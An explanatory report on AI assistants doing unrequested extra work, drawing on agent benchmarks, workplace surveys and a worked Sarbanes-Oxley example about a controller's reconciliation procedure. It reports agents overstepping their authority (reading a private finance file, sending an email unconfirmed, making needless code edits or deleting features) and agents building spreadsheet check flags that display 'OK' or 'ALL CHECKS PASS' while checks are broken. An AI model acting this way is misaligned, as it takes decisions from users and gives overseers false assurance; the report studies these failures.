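In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues told models to ask a clarifying question whenever it was unclear which tools a request needed. The ratio of tools called to tools needed fell from 1.72 to 1.09. Part of this reduction is artificial because the benchmark didn't reply to questions. An agent that asked one therefore made no tool calls at all, and the share of necessary tools that agents called also fell, from about 93% to 74%.

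Some of the surplus in the experiment could also come from the standard prompt, which served as the baseline for the comparison. It gave the model a list of tools and told it to "Use them to help the user". The model might have taken this as encouragement to look up more than it otherwise would have.

Differences between harnesses are even harder to interpret. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third. The harnesses differed in their built-in instructions, their tools and how they ran the model, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't isolate the effect of any one component. A proper test of the instructions would change only one sentence, from "ask if you are unsure" to "keep going until you have finished".

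### Is it only a lack of ability?

A sceptic could say that we don't need any of these five causes to explain why assistants overstep. On this view, they do it because they aren't yet good enough at working out what people want, and better models will stop doing it.

A general lack of ability doesn't seem to explain the extra work. If it did, more reasoning should help, but on average it made almost no difference in AuthorizationBench. In OverAct, the same models that called too many tools for vague requests chose almost perfectly when the wording was precise. Surplus calls also increased with model tier in the Qwen family, from a ratio of 1.50 for the lightweight Flash to 1.65 for Plus and 1.74 for the top-tier Max. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had a ratio of 2.39, compared with 1.18 for the older DeepSeek-v3, although the older model also missed more of the tools it needed.

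Randomness in how language models choose their words doesn't explain the surplus either. A setting called temperature controls that randomness. Zhang and colleagues ran the same requests at three temperatures, including zero, and found no significant difference in surplus calls (p = 0.37).

More thinking may even give a model more chances to think of extras. The researchers examined 480 records of reasoning by two Qwen models, and in about a third of them the model listed related information that the user might also need. In those cases it called about four times as many tools as necessary, compared with 1.07 times in the rest. The lists may not have caused the extra calls, since a vague request could lead to both. Among vague requests alone, the length of the reasoning was almost unrelated to the number of extra calls.

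Still, lack of ability explains some cases. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched elsewhere on the computer, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing. An agent that knew where to look would have had no reason to open that file. But such cases are a small minority, since only 8% of the runs in which agents overstepped ended with the task incomplete.

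These results don't refute a narrower version of the sceptic's argument. Judging what a particular person would want is itself an ability, and a model could be excellent at accounting but poor at this. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily help, especially if the model lacks the relevant facts. For example, the controller's assistant can't deduce from a request for one page whether her company is publicly listed.

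### Which causes have the best evidence?

The table ranks the causes by the strength of the evidence that they lead assistants to do surplus work.

| Cause | Best evidence | Strength | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstated scope | Changing only the wording of a request changes how much agents do | Experimental, in several models | Actions, mainly looking up data |
| 2. Training that favours fuller answers | Changing only how a checklist adds up points changes what a model learns | Experimental, but in small models | The content of single answers |
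| 3. Tests that ignore surplus work | Agents get full marks while overstepping | Strong that tests miss it, only plausible that this causes it | Actions |
| 4. Instructions to keep going | Telling models to ask questions reduces surplus calls | Indirect, and partly an artefact of the test | Actions |
| 5. Documents that come in sets | Surplus calls stay close to the subject of the request | Hypothesis | No direct evidence on documents |

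The order of the third and fourth causes is debatable. It would be easy to test the effect of changing one sentence in an agent's instructions, and a clear result could justify moving instructions up to second place. It would be much harder to find out how far success tests have shaped commercial models, because only the developers know which tests they used to train and select those models.

The ranking also doesn't show how much each cause contributes in a particular case. The evidence is strongest for unstated scope, but that explains only why the controller's assistant had to guess. Of the five ideas, only the least tested, that documents come in sets, would explain why it guessed Sarbanes-Oxley.

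## What does unwanted extra work cost?

Unwanted extra work takes time to read and remove, and it can contain mistakes that nobody looks for. It can also take a decision away from the person who should make it, or leave someone responsible for material they never requested. These problems often affect different people.

| Cost | In the controller's case | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and deciding | Working out whether the control matrix matters | The controller, and anyone she forwards it to |
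| Removal | Separating the page she wanted from the rest | The controller |
| Hidden errors | A wrong statement in a document she didn't plan to check | Whoever relies on the document |
| Loss of control | The assistant has made a choice that was hers | The controller |
| Responsibility | Somebody later asks why the company isn't following its own testing plan | The controller and her employer |

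Most of the evidence on these costs is about AI output in general or changes to code. The closest evidence on extra documents comes from one small experiment that involved an unexpected file.

### Reading and deciding

The best-known figures come from a survey about "workslop", AI-generated content that looks finished but isn't much use. BetterUp, a leadership coaching platform (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025), and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* reports that 40% believed they had received workslop in the past month. Each instance took an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves.

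BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if about 40% of the employees bear the monthly cost:

10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million

If all of them did, the total would be $22 million. Respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and estimate how long the problem took them. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,004 people in one place and 1,150 in another, and ends its article by promoting a platform it sells to employers. The survey is reasonable evidence that many workers have this complaint, but its dollar figures are much less reliable.

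The term "workslop" also covers AI output in general, so it includes a poor report that somebody requested. It might not include the controller's extra documents, because they look competent and have some substance.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar burden at the software company JetBrains. Of the 299 employees who answered its survey, 55% had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. Handling it took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. JetBrains makes AI tools itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Team leads were more likely to have handled such material (73%, compared with 50% of other staff), and BetterUp found a similar gap between managers and the people they manage. But the JetBrains survey, too, covers all suspected AI material, whether or not anyone wanted it.

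Attaching a warning to a document still leaves the reader to check it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of eliminating it. One hated receiving AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, because it felt like "subcontracting the work to ME!" The controller would similarly be passing work to a colleague if she forwarded the surplus documents and asked whether they were any good.

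Company records give firmer evidence than people's recollections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The number of changes eventually rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Changes the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to final acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

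*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports a much larger figure from Faros AI, a company that sells developer analytics. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use and found a 441.5% increase in median review time. Other things may have changed between those periods, so the 20% estimate is more informative about AI-written changes. Neither figure isolates unrequested work, but they show that review can become a bottleneck when work becomes easier to produce, and surplus work adds to the review queue.

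People also use AI to give themselves more to do. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, spent eight months observing a 200-person technology company and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts that employees took on work that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They often felt excited at the time but busier and more stretched overall. These workers expanded their own jobs, so the study isn't evidence about assistants exceeding their task. Still, an assistant that gives someone a ready-made testing plan makes it easier to take on the testing.

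### Removing what nobody wanted

Unwanted changes mixed into wanted work are much harder to remove than a separate file. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up successful code changes automatically. In one, they asked each model to justify every block of its own changes and dropped the blocks it couldn't justify. This removed only 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of what it dropped was needed.

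The second method removed any block that could be deleted without making the available tests fail. It caught 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and about 11% of the resulting solutions no longer completed the task. Someone who wants to remove only the unneeded blocks therefore still has to look at the changes. The second method could be tried on fewer than half of the solutions, so the two methods aren't perfectly comparable.

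Documents don't have tests that fail when someone deletes a necessary paragraph. Suppose the controller deletes the control matrix, but her one-page procedure includes the line "see the matrix for who approves differences". She might not discover the gap until the end of the month.

### Errors nobody planned to look for

Extra work can break something that already worked. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tested a system in which AI agents criticise one another's plans for changing code. One task was to add an option for header rows to a tool that writes tables. A single agent did this in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the system with critics, the reviewing agent asked what would happen if a user called the tool's reading function separately, which wasn't part of the task. The main agent then added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line solution failed. This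 is a single example chosen to illustrate a weakness of the system, so we can't use it to estimate how often such failures happen.

Agents can also change work that needed no change. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked agents to review and fix five code changes that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. A request to fix code implies that it is broken, which partly excuses the agents, but a competent reviewer would have said that the code was fine.

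People can only correct errors they notice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out defects that nobody has found yet.

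*Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI speeds up the first draft, but the reviewer misses some errors that must be corrected later. Faster drafting can then slow the whole workflow. This seems especially likely with documents nobody requested. The controller knows how her company reconciles its bank account, so she can fairly quickly check the page she requested. She may know much less about control testing, and she hasn't set aside time to check a testing plan she didn't request.

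### Losing control of the decision

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for objecting to an agent's action despite being satisfied with the result. In their OpenClaw experiment, 20 students rated each of five tasks from 1 to 5. For the email to a professor, trust averaged 3.10 and wanting the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65. For the other four tasks, trust averaged between 3.80 and 3.95, and wanting the agent to ask first averaged between 2.40 and 2.85. All 20 students said the lack of a confirmation step was the riskiest part of the email task.

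The stakes alone don't explain this. Checking whether a graded assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes than finding a date in a folder, yet students rated the two similarly, probably because they could check the agent's answer before acting on it. The email went to another person, and the students couldn't take it back.

The task was to draft and send the email, which makes it a weaker example of unrequested work. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it and objected mainly that it hadn't waited for a review. The email also received the lowest rating for success (3.70), so some of the loss of trust may reflect its quality. The experiment shows that people can object to an action even when the output is good. It can't show directly that they mind unauthorised actions more than mistakes, because it had no comparison task in which the agent stayed within its authority but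 did the work badly.

The scheduling task is closer to the controller's case. OpenClaw gave students a two-day schedule in its reply and also saved it as a file, and eight of the 20 said the file surprised them. One complained that the agent created an extra file and "failed to mention" it. Trust remained high, at 3.85, so an unexpected but harmless file seems to bother people far less than an unexpected email. Mentioning the file might have prevented most of the objections. All the students studied computer science at one university and did the tasks in the same order, using a test email account. Accountants working with real records might react more strongly.

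Some people dislike even being offered an addition. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) tested a writing tool that made suggestions unprompted. One participant felt that unsolicited ideas about themes had "invaded" their territory. The researchers expected participants to feel less ownership of their text, but found no decline. They suggest this may be because people feel free to reject suggestions they made no effort to request.

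### Responsibility for what is kept

Accountants have long found that well-meant extra work can create responsibility. An accounting firm and its client normally agree on the firm's services in an engagement letter. *Don't let scope creep lead you out of bounds* (2015), a Journal of Accountancy column by a risk director at the insurer CNA, reports that a "significant number" of liability claims against firms in one US insurance programme involve disputes over the scope of work. In these cases, the accountant had often expanded the work while trying to give good service.

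In one case, a small accounting firm reconciled a client's bank accounts and tidied up its records every year so that it could prepare the client's tax return. When the client discovered that an employee had been stealing, it sued the firm, arguing that accountants so involved with the books should have noticed. The extra work gave the client grounds to claim that the firm had taken on responsibility for detecting theft.

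Another client, a medical practice, made a similar argument after accusing its accounting staff of embezzling millions of dollars through a fictitious payroll. Journal of Accountancy's *Small actions, big fallout* (2022) explains that the accountant's working papers suggested a wider scope than the engagement letter did. The claim cost more than $900,000, including the settlement and defence costs. The accountant had also noticed serious weaknesses in the practice's controls but didn't tell the client, though doing so would have taken very little effort. The case therefore doesn't show that doing less is always safer.

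Journal of Accountancy's *Blocking and tackling* reports that 56% of the tax claims made in 2024 against firms in the programme concerned a service with no engagement letter. To judge whether setting clear limits in a letter prevents claims, we would also need to know what share of all tax engagements lack one. If that share were also 56%, the letters would make no difference to how often clients sue. They could still help firms defend themselves once a client sues. A defence lawyer told the journal that scope disputes are always difficult to defend without a letter.

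People who keep and use an AI assistant's extra work are responsible for it, even though they may not have examined it closely. In a survey of software organisations for *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), 72.7% of respondents said developers should be accountable for AI-generated code, but only 52.3% said experts individually reviewed the outputs.

Reviewers also want to know who will be responsible for the work after they accept it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code. Respondents were more willing to review AI-written contributions that had a limited scope, an explanation, evidence of checking and an identifiable owner. The researchers call the absence of an explanation, checking or an owner "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to make up for it. An unrequested document is likely to have a lot of this debt,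 because nobody commissioned it and so nobody can explain why the company needs it.

### What the additions are worth

Some additions are useful, and the best measurement of this comes from the tests that coding agents add to their work. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the code from 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of all the bugs and 22.7% of those that the benchmark's own tests had missed. A developer who deleted every extra test to keep the change small would lose that protection.

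This is a clear benefit, but many developers expect tests with a code change, so some of these additions were probably within scope. The researchers also didn't measure how much time people would need to read and maintain them. Nobody appears to have measured how much time unrequested additions to code or documents save or take up overall.

AI use in general can save a lot of time. When technical staff at JetBrains evaluated a coding agent, they reported in 91% of evaluations that it had saved time that week, with a median saving of 10 hours. The question didn't cover time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material or separate requested work from extras.

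The evidence about unrequested offers is better. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 professional developers a tool that suggested code improvements without being asked, and it made 229 suggestions over five days. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared just after they had saved a finished piece of work, but dismissed 62% of those that appeared after they had rejected an edit by the AI. On average, they took 45 seconds to interpret an unrequested suggestion and 101 seconds to interpret help they had requested. An offer can therefore be quick to consider, especially at a natural break.

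### Should the assistant do the work or offer it?

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, combines these drawbacks and benefits. Suppose the assistant could add a control matrix to the controller's procedure. Let p be the chance that she wants it and v its value to her if she does. Reviewing it takes r minutes, and cleaning up an unwanted one takes c minutes. If the assistant offers first, she spends q minutes reading the offer and, if she accepts, loses d minutes waiting for the matrix.

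If the assistant does the work unasked, the expected gain is

pv − r − (1 − p)c

She has to review the matrix whether or not she wants it. If the assistant offers first, the expected gain is

p(v − r − d) − q

Now she always reads the offer, but reviews the matrix only if she wants it. With v = 60, r = 20, c = 15, d = 5 and q = 1, the results in minutes are:

| Chance she wants it | Do it unasked | Offer it first |
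|---|---|---|
| 30% | −12.5 | 9.5 |
| 85% | 28.75 | 28.75 |
| 95% | 36.25 | 32.25 |

The answer reverses because the two approaches waste time in different circumstances. Doing the work wastes 35 minutes of review and clean-up when she doesn't want it. Offering wastes a minute every time, plus five minutes of delay when she does want it. At 30%, the unwanted matrix is the likelier outcome and the more expensive one. At 95% it is so unlikely that the small cost of asking matters more. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that doing the work is better when

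pd + q > (1 − p)(r + c)

which here means a chance above 85%.

The value of the work, v, has dropped out. It affects whether the matrix is worth having, but not whether the assistant should ask first, because she gets that value either way if she wants it. If the assistant thinks extra work could be extremely useful, that is therefore a good reason to offer it, but a poor reason to do it without asking.

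A small chance can also be enough to justify offering to do the extra work, but not doing it unasked. With the numbers here, at a 10% chance, an offer gains 2.5 minutes on average, while doing the work loses 27.5. In the OverAct calculation, which had no option to offer, a 10% chance could be enough to act.

Real values of p are hard to find. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, an AI code review tool, some of them because the suggestion was out of scope. If the controller wanted extras as often as those developers accepted reviews, p would be about 44%. Doing the work would then lose about 2 minutes and offering would gain about 14. But the developers were judging suggestions about code, and a finance team might want extra documents much more or less often.

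Changing the other numbers can move the 85% threshold a long way. If the controller is in meetings all afternoon and loses 30 minutes by waiting, it falls to 52%. If three people each have to spend 20 minutes reviewing the matrix, it rises to 92.5%. For an email that would take 100 hours to fix, it is 99.9%. At the other extreme, the lawyer's assistant should include its one-sentence warning about the liability cap, because an offer to mention the problem would take as long to read as the warning.

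The model leaves out some important costs. It assumes that the controller reviews the matrix properly, but she might skim it, save 15 minutes and miss an error. It also counts each offer as a separate minute lost, though ten in a row would be more than ten times as annoying as one. In the writing study, a red dot announcing a suggestion was enough to make some participants feel more time pressure.

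The assistant also has to estimate p, and it may be overconfident. If it believes p is 95% when it is really 70%, it will do the work and save her 17.5 minutes on average, when offering would have saved 23.5. If it believes p is 70% when it is really 95%, it will offer and save her 32.25 minutes instead of 36.25. She loses 6 minutes to overconfidence and 4 to excessive caution. That difference is small for a document, but overconfidence is by far the worse mistake when nobody can undo the action.

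## What happens when an assistant adds Sarbanes-Oxley documentation?

If the controller deletes the extra documents, she loses perhaps half an hour. If her company adopts them, it could spend more than 60 hours a year on controls and tests that it mostly doesn't need. If she files them unread, she loses almost no time, but the company's files then describe controls that nobody performs. The case and the hours are invented, but the legal duties are real.

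### Three duties and who has them

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives separate duties to a company's top officers, its management and its auditor.

Section 302 requires a company's principal executive and financial officers to certify each annual and quarterly report, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's online library of laws. FindLaw's copy of the section lists what they certify, including that they are responsible for internal controls, have designed those controls so that important information reaches the officers, and have evaluated them within the 90 days before the report. The assistant's quarterly form is one of the internal certificates that many companies also ask less senior managers to sign, so that the officers have something to rely on.

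Section 404(a) requires management to assess whether internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of each fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment and report on it. The official text on govinfo exempts "emerging growth companies" from the auditor requirement. These companies have annual revenue below $1.235 billion and lose the status no later than about five years after listing, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Section 404(c), reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code*, also exempts any company that is neither a "large accelerated filer" nor an "accelerated filer". Broadly, a company is in neither category if its public float (the value of the shares that outside investors hold) is under $75 million, or if its float is under $700 million and its revenue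 is under $100 million.

| Company | Officers certify (302) | Management assesses (404(a)) | Auditor attests (404(b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, with no reports to file | No | No | No |
| Listed, but small or new enough for an exemption | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other listed companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed exempting many more listed companies from the auditor's attestation, in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Goodwin Procter's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* explains that the public float required to be a large accelerated filer would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, and a company would have to meet that threshold for two consecutive years. All other companies would be exempt. The SEC estimates that the exempt share of registrants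 would grow from 51.9% to 80.7%, Gibson Dunn reports. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes that management would still have to make its own assessment.

The companies in that larger category account for 6.5% of total public float, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, so most of the market by value would keep the attestation. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC in July, objects that Congress meant the lighter rules for new companies to be temporary and that the proposal would make them the permanent default. The SEC had not adopted the proposal as of late October 2026.

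Even under the current rules, more than half of registrants don't need an auditor's attestation, and private companies don't need one. So without information about the controller's company, an assistant that assumes an auditor will examine her paperwork is making a poor guess.

### The documents the assistant added

Suppose the assistant writes the one-page procedure and then adds four documents: a process narrative, a matrix of eight controls, a test plan and a sign-off form.

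The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) defines a control as a set of policies, procedures and activities designed to meet an objective, and gives reconciliations as an example. The page the controller requested therefore already describes a control. The SEC also accepts policy manuals, internal memos and forms as documentation, so her page might be the only written description the control needs.

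A process narrative describes in prose how a transaction moves through a company and who handles it at each step. The assistant's four-page narrative follows a supplier payment from the invoice to the bank statement.

A risk and control matrix is a table that pairs each thing that could go wrong with the control meant to prevent or detect it. It usually also lists who is responsible for the control, how often they perform it and what evidence they keep.

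A test plan describes how someone will check whether the controls work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its standard for auditing these controls, *AS 2201*, distinguishes design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control is designed effectively if it would prevent or detect a serious error when competent people perform it as prescribed, and it operates effectively if they do perform it that way. Suppose the accountant checks the company's cash records against a bank statement he has retyped himself. The design is poor because he could change the figures. Checking against the bank's own statement is a better design, but the control still fails to operate effectively if he skips August.

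On the sign-off form, a manager certifies every quarter that all eight controls worked. The form looks the most official of the four documents but provides the weakest evidence, because a signature is little more than a written answer to "did you do it?" The PCAOB ranks an auditor's tests from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. It doesn't accept asking alone. The SEC similarly gives less weight to an assessment by the person who performs the control.

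### Eight controls, three of them in use

Suppose the company's only accountant pays the suppliers and also reconciles the bank account, and the controller reviews his work. The assistant has none of this information, so it fills the matrix with controls that would suit a larger company.

| Control in the matrix | What happens at the company |
|---|---|
| 1. The accountant reconciles the account every month | He does |
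| 2. The controller reviews the reconciliation against the bank's own statement | She does |
| 3. The controller approves corrections to the cash account | She does |
| 4. Someone who can't make payments prepares the reconciliation | The accountant does both jobs |
| 5. The treasury manager reviews old differences every week | There is no treasury manager |
| 6. The finance chief approves differences over $1,000 | The controller deals with them |
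| 7. The IT department checks every quarter who can use the online bank | Nobody checks |
| 8. Internal audit repeats one reconciliation every quarter | There is no internal audit department |

Each row is sensible accounting, and someone who doesn't know the company couldn't tell which five are made up. If a manager signs the quarterly form without checking it, the form will contain five false statements each time, or 20 a year.

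*Second Line Ready*, by the accounting firm Weaver, warns that good control design doesn't depend on the volume of documentation. A description should be detailed enough to explain how the control catches errors and precise enough to match what people actually do. Most rows in the assistant's matrix would explain how the control catches errors, but five wouldn't match what people do.

### Which controls count?

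The assistant may also have ticked the "key control" column for all eight rows. The ticks have no legal effect, because management decides which controls it relies on in its assessment.

The SEC tells management to start with the risks of a material misstatement, meaning an error in the financial statements large enough to matter to investors, and then look for controls that adequately address those risks. Management doesn't have to identify every control in a process, document every process that affects financial reporting, or include redundant controls (unless the redundancy is needed). For example, if one check at the end of each period is enough to catch a material error in interest expense, management may not need to include any other control over interest expense in its assessment, even if several exist.

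Auditors have similar freedom. Under AS 2201, they test the controls that are important to their conclusion about each significant risk. They needn't test redundant controls, or controls whose failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. The PCAOB adds that the choice depends on how well a control addresses the risk, whatever its label. Its examples are labels such as "preventive control", but the same reasoning applies to "key control". Amendments to the standard that take effect on December 15, 2026 don't change the rules on choosing controls.

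If the controller's company is listed, management might rely on controls 1 and 2, which together should reveal whether the recorded cash is wrong. Control 3 is useful, but management could reasonably leave it out of the assessment because a wrong correction would probably show up in the next reconciliation.

The amount of evidence also depends on risk. The SEC considers both how likely the account is to contain a material error and how likely the control is to fail. Cash is easy to steal, which makes a material error more likely, but a reconciliation is simple and needs little judgement, which makes the control less likely to fail. So management can't assume that minimal evidence is enough for the bank account, but the account doesn't need the most extensive testing either. Where the overall risk is low, management may rely on ongoing monitoring without direct tests. In a small company with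 centralised operations, managers may learn enough from working with the controls every day.

Even with this flexibility, a listed company must keep some records. Management must have reasonable support for its assessment, including a description of the controls it relies on. If management relies on its own daily involvement, it should consider writing down how that involvement gave it enough evidence, though memos and emails may be enough. It also has to consider matters that affect the whole company, such as whether a senior manager could override the controls. The controller's single page could be adequate for the reconciliation but only a small part of what a listed company needs.

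### When does a paper control become a deficiency?

Under the SEC's guidance, the question is whether a company has controls in use that adequately address its financial reporting risks. A control that exists only on paper therefore isn't automatically a deficiency. It matters if the company needs it, so the answer differs across the five fictional rows.

For example, the document describes a weekly review by the treasury manager that nobody does. The monthly reconciliation catches the same errors soon enough, so the company should correct the document and doesn't need to start doing the review.

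The problem with the fourth control, which separates payments from reconciliation, is more serious. An accountant who does both jobs could pay himself and hide the payment in the reconciliation. The PCAOB accepts that small companies may have too few staff to separate duties and may use other controls instead. If the controller gets the statement directly from the bank and compares it carefully with the reconciliation, her review may be enough. If she only initials the page, the company has a deficiency in design, because a necessary control is missing. The company would have this deficiency without the assistant's matrix, but the matrix makes it harder to discover because readers would think someone other than the accountant prepares the reconciliation.

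Suppose the company decides to rely on the quarterly check of who can use the online bank. The IT department does the check in March but forgets it in June and September. If the control was properly designed, this is a deficiency in operation. A control can have some exceptions and still be effective, so one missed check might not matter, but missing two out of three is hard to excuse.

The next step is to judge how severe a deficiency is. A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time, even if no misstatement has occurred. If a material weakness still exists at the end of the year, management must disclose it and can't call the company's controls effective. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of those overseeing the company's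 reporting. Management reports it to the audit committee and the auditor.

Suppose the company's records show $2 million in the bank, an error of $150,000 would be material, and the controller has stopped comparing the reconciliation with the bank's statement. Under AS 2201, an account can generally be overstated by no more than its recorded amount, so the possible overstatement is as much as $2 million. Skipping the comparison could well be a material weakness.

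But suppose the finance chief also compares the recorded balance with the bank's own figure every month, and traces any difference over $20,000 to its source. If the accountant stole $5,000 a month and left it out of the records, the difference would reach $25,000 in the fifth month, and the finance chief would trace it while it was still far below $150,000. The monthly comparison is a compensating control, meaning that it makes up for another control that has failed. It would probably keep the problem from being a material weakness. If the finance chief ignored differences under $200,000, the comparison would be too imprecise to help.

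### Deleting, filing or adopting the documents

If the controller deletes the documents, the company's legal position doesn't change, because deleting the description of a control doesn't stop anyone performing it. She spends perhaps 30 minutes reading the documents and checking that her one-page procedure doesn't refer to them. Workers in the BetterUp survey reported a much higher average of nearly two hours for each piece of workslop, but the controller's documents are short and she doesn't have to redo anything. However, rows 4 and 7 of the matrix point to real risks, which she won't notice if she deletes it without reading it.

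Filing the documents unread takes five minutes, but they cause problems if someone later treats them as accurate. A new finance chief might use the matrix to prepare management's assessment, or rely on the signed quarterly forms when certifying a report under section 302. An auditor might find the matrix during a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a transaction through the company and questions the staff about the prescribed controls. The accountant would then have to explain that there is no treasury manager, and the auditor would have to work out whether that matters.

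If it takes half an hour per control to find out what really happens, and two hours to correct the documents, the clean-up takes six hours:

8 × 0.5 + 2 = 6

Filing the form saves the controller 25 minutes compared with reading and deleting it. But filing takes more time on average if the chance of a later 360-minute clean-up is above 25/360, or about 7%. This calculation leaves out the harm if an officer relies on a false form and nobody discovers it.

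If the company adopts everything, it has to correct the documents, reassign the work of the treasury manager and the internal auditors, start performing the five missing controls, test all eight, and complete the form every quarter. The hours below are assumptions and exclude the three controls the company already performs.

| Work in the first year | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the documents | Once | 6 |
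| Have someone else prepare the reconciliation | 30 extra minutes a month | 6 |
| Review old differences | 15 minutes a week | 13 |
| Get the finance chief's approval | 10 minutes a month | 2 |
| Check access to the online bank | 1 hour a quarter | 4 |
| Repeat a reconciliation | 2 hours a quarter | 8 |
| Test all eight controls | 3 hours each | 24 |
| Complete the sign-off form | 1 hour a quarter | 4 |
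| Total | | 67 |

Later years would take slightly less time, since the company would only have to update the documents. Testing time is the least certain figure. If testing took one hour per control, the total would be 51 hours, and at eight hours per control it would be 107. Neither total includes the auditor's time.

A listed company could cut the work from 67 hours to 24 by being more selective. It could fix the two likely gaps by having someone else prepare the reconciliation (6 hours) and checking access to the online bank (4 hours). It could then test those two controls along with the reconciliation and the controller's review (12 hours), and describe them (2 hours). A private company could make the same two improvements without the formal tests in about 12 hours.

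The controls have some value, since a weekly review might catch a bank error three weeks sooner. But the company should decide whether that is worth 13 hours a year, and it won't have decided if it adopts the matrix because it was already there.

### Checks that display "OK" when they are broken

A control can also exist without working. The best evidence that AI agents produce such controls comes from financial spreadsheets. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, the benchmark whose grading criteria give credit for documenting a workbook's purpose. In each of its 101 tasks, an agent has to build a financial model from a workbook containing only instructions, inputs and questions.

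The researchers asked for the checks. They gave every agent a set of "house standards", like a firm's internal guidelines, which called for a tab of checks and a single flag on the cover that turns red if any check fails. The results are therefore evidence of how well agents do requested work, and can't show how often they add checks that nobody wanted.

Nearly every agent supplied a tab of checks, but in dozens of workbooks the flag could display "OK" while some of the checks were broken. In one workbook by Grok 4.6, the flag used this formula:

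IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "FAIL") = 0, "OK", "FAIL")

It counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL" and displays "OK" if there are none. But a check that can't run shows an error such as #VALUE!, which the formula doesn't count. All 24 checks in that range could break and the flag would still display "OK". If every row should contain a check, a safer formula counts the passes:

IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "OK") = 24, "OK", "FAIL")

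With one broken check, the count is 23 and the flag displays "FAIL".

Other workbooks had flags that couldn't change. In Anthropic's add-in for Excel, Claude Opus 5 often wrote the flag as plain text or coloured it permanently green. One of its summaries read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculations contained errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a check that could never fail. It set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, as an average always does.

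Under AS 2201, these are design faults, because the check wouldn't meet its objective even if it operated exactly as written. Poeltl and colleagues point out that a false all-clear is worse for a client than no feedback. They evaluated about 2,000 attempts, so a fault in dozens of workbooks is far from universal, but it recurred across several agents.

The same fault would be more dangerous in a check that nobody requested. Suppose the assistant adds a green "reconciled" flag to the controller's workbook. She hasn't planned to test it and might start looking at the flag instead of the figures. She can test it in a minute by entering a wrong balance, then text where a number belongs, and seeing whether the flag changes each time.

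### When the extra documents are worth having

The assistant should still pay attention to controls, even though it shouldn't add the four documents. Suppose the controller's request mentions that the accountant pays the suppliers and will also prepare the reconciliation. The assistant should write the page and add one line: "The same person makes payments and reconciles the account, so does anyone else check the bank's own statement?" This takes a few seconds to read and might reveal the most serious weakness in the process. It is also clearly helpful initiative, because the controller decides what to do about it.

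The assistant would do better to ask whether the company segregates duties than to announce "you have no segregation of duties," which could easily be wrong. The controller asked for one page about one task, and the company may have controls that she had no reason to mention. If she didn't mention who makes the payments, the assistant has even less basis for a warning. It could still include lines in the procedure for the names of the reconciliation's preparer and reviewer, which any reader would expect.

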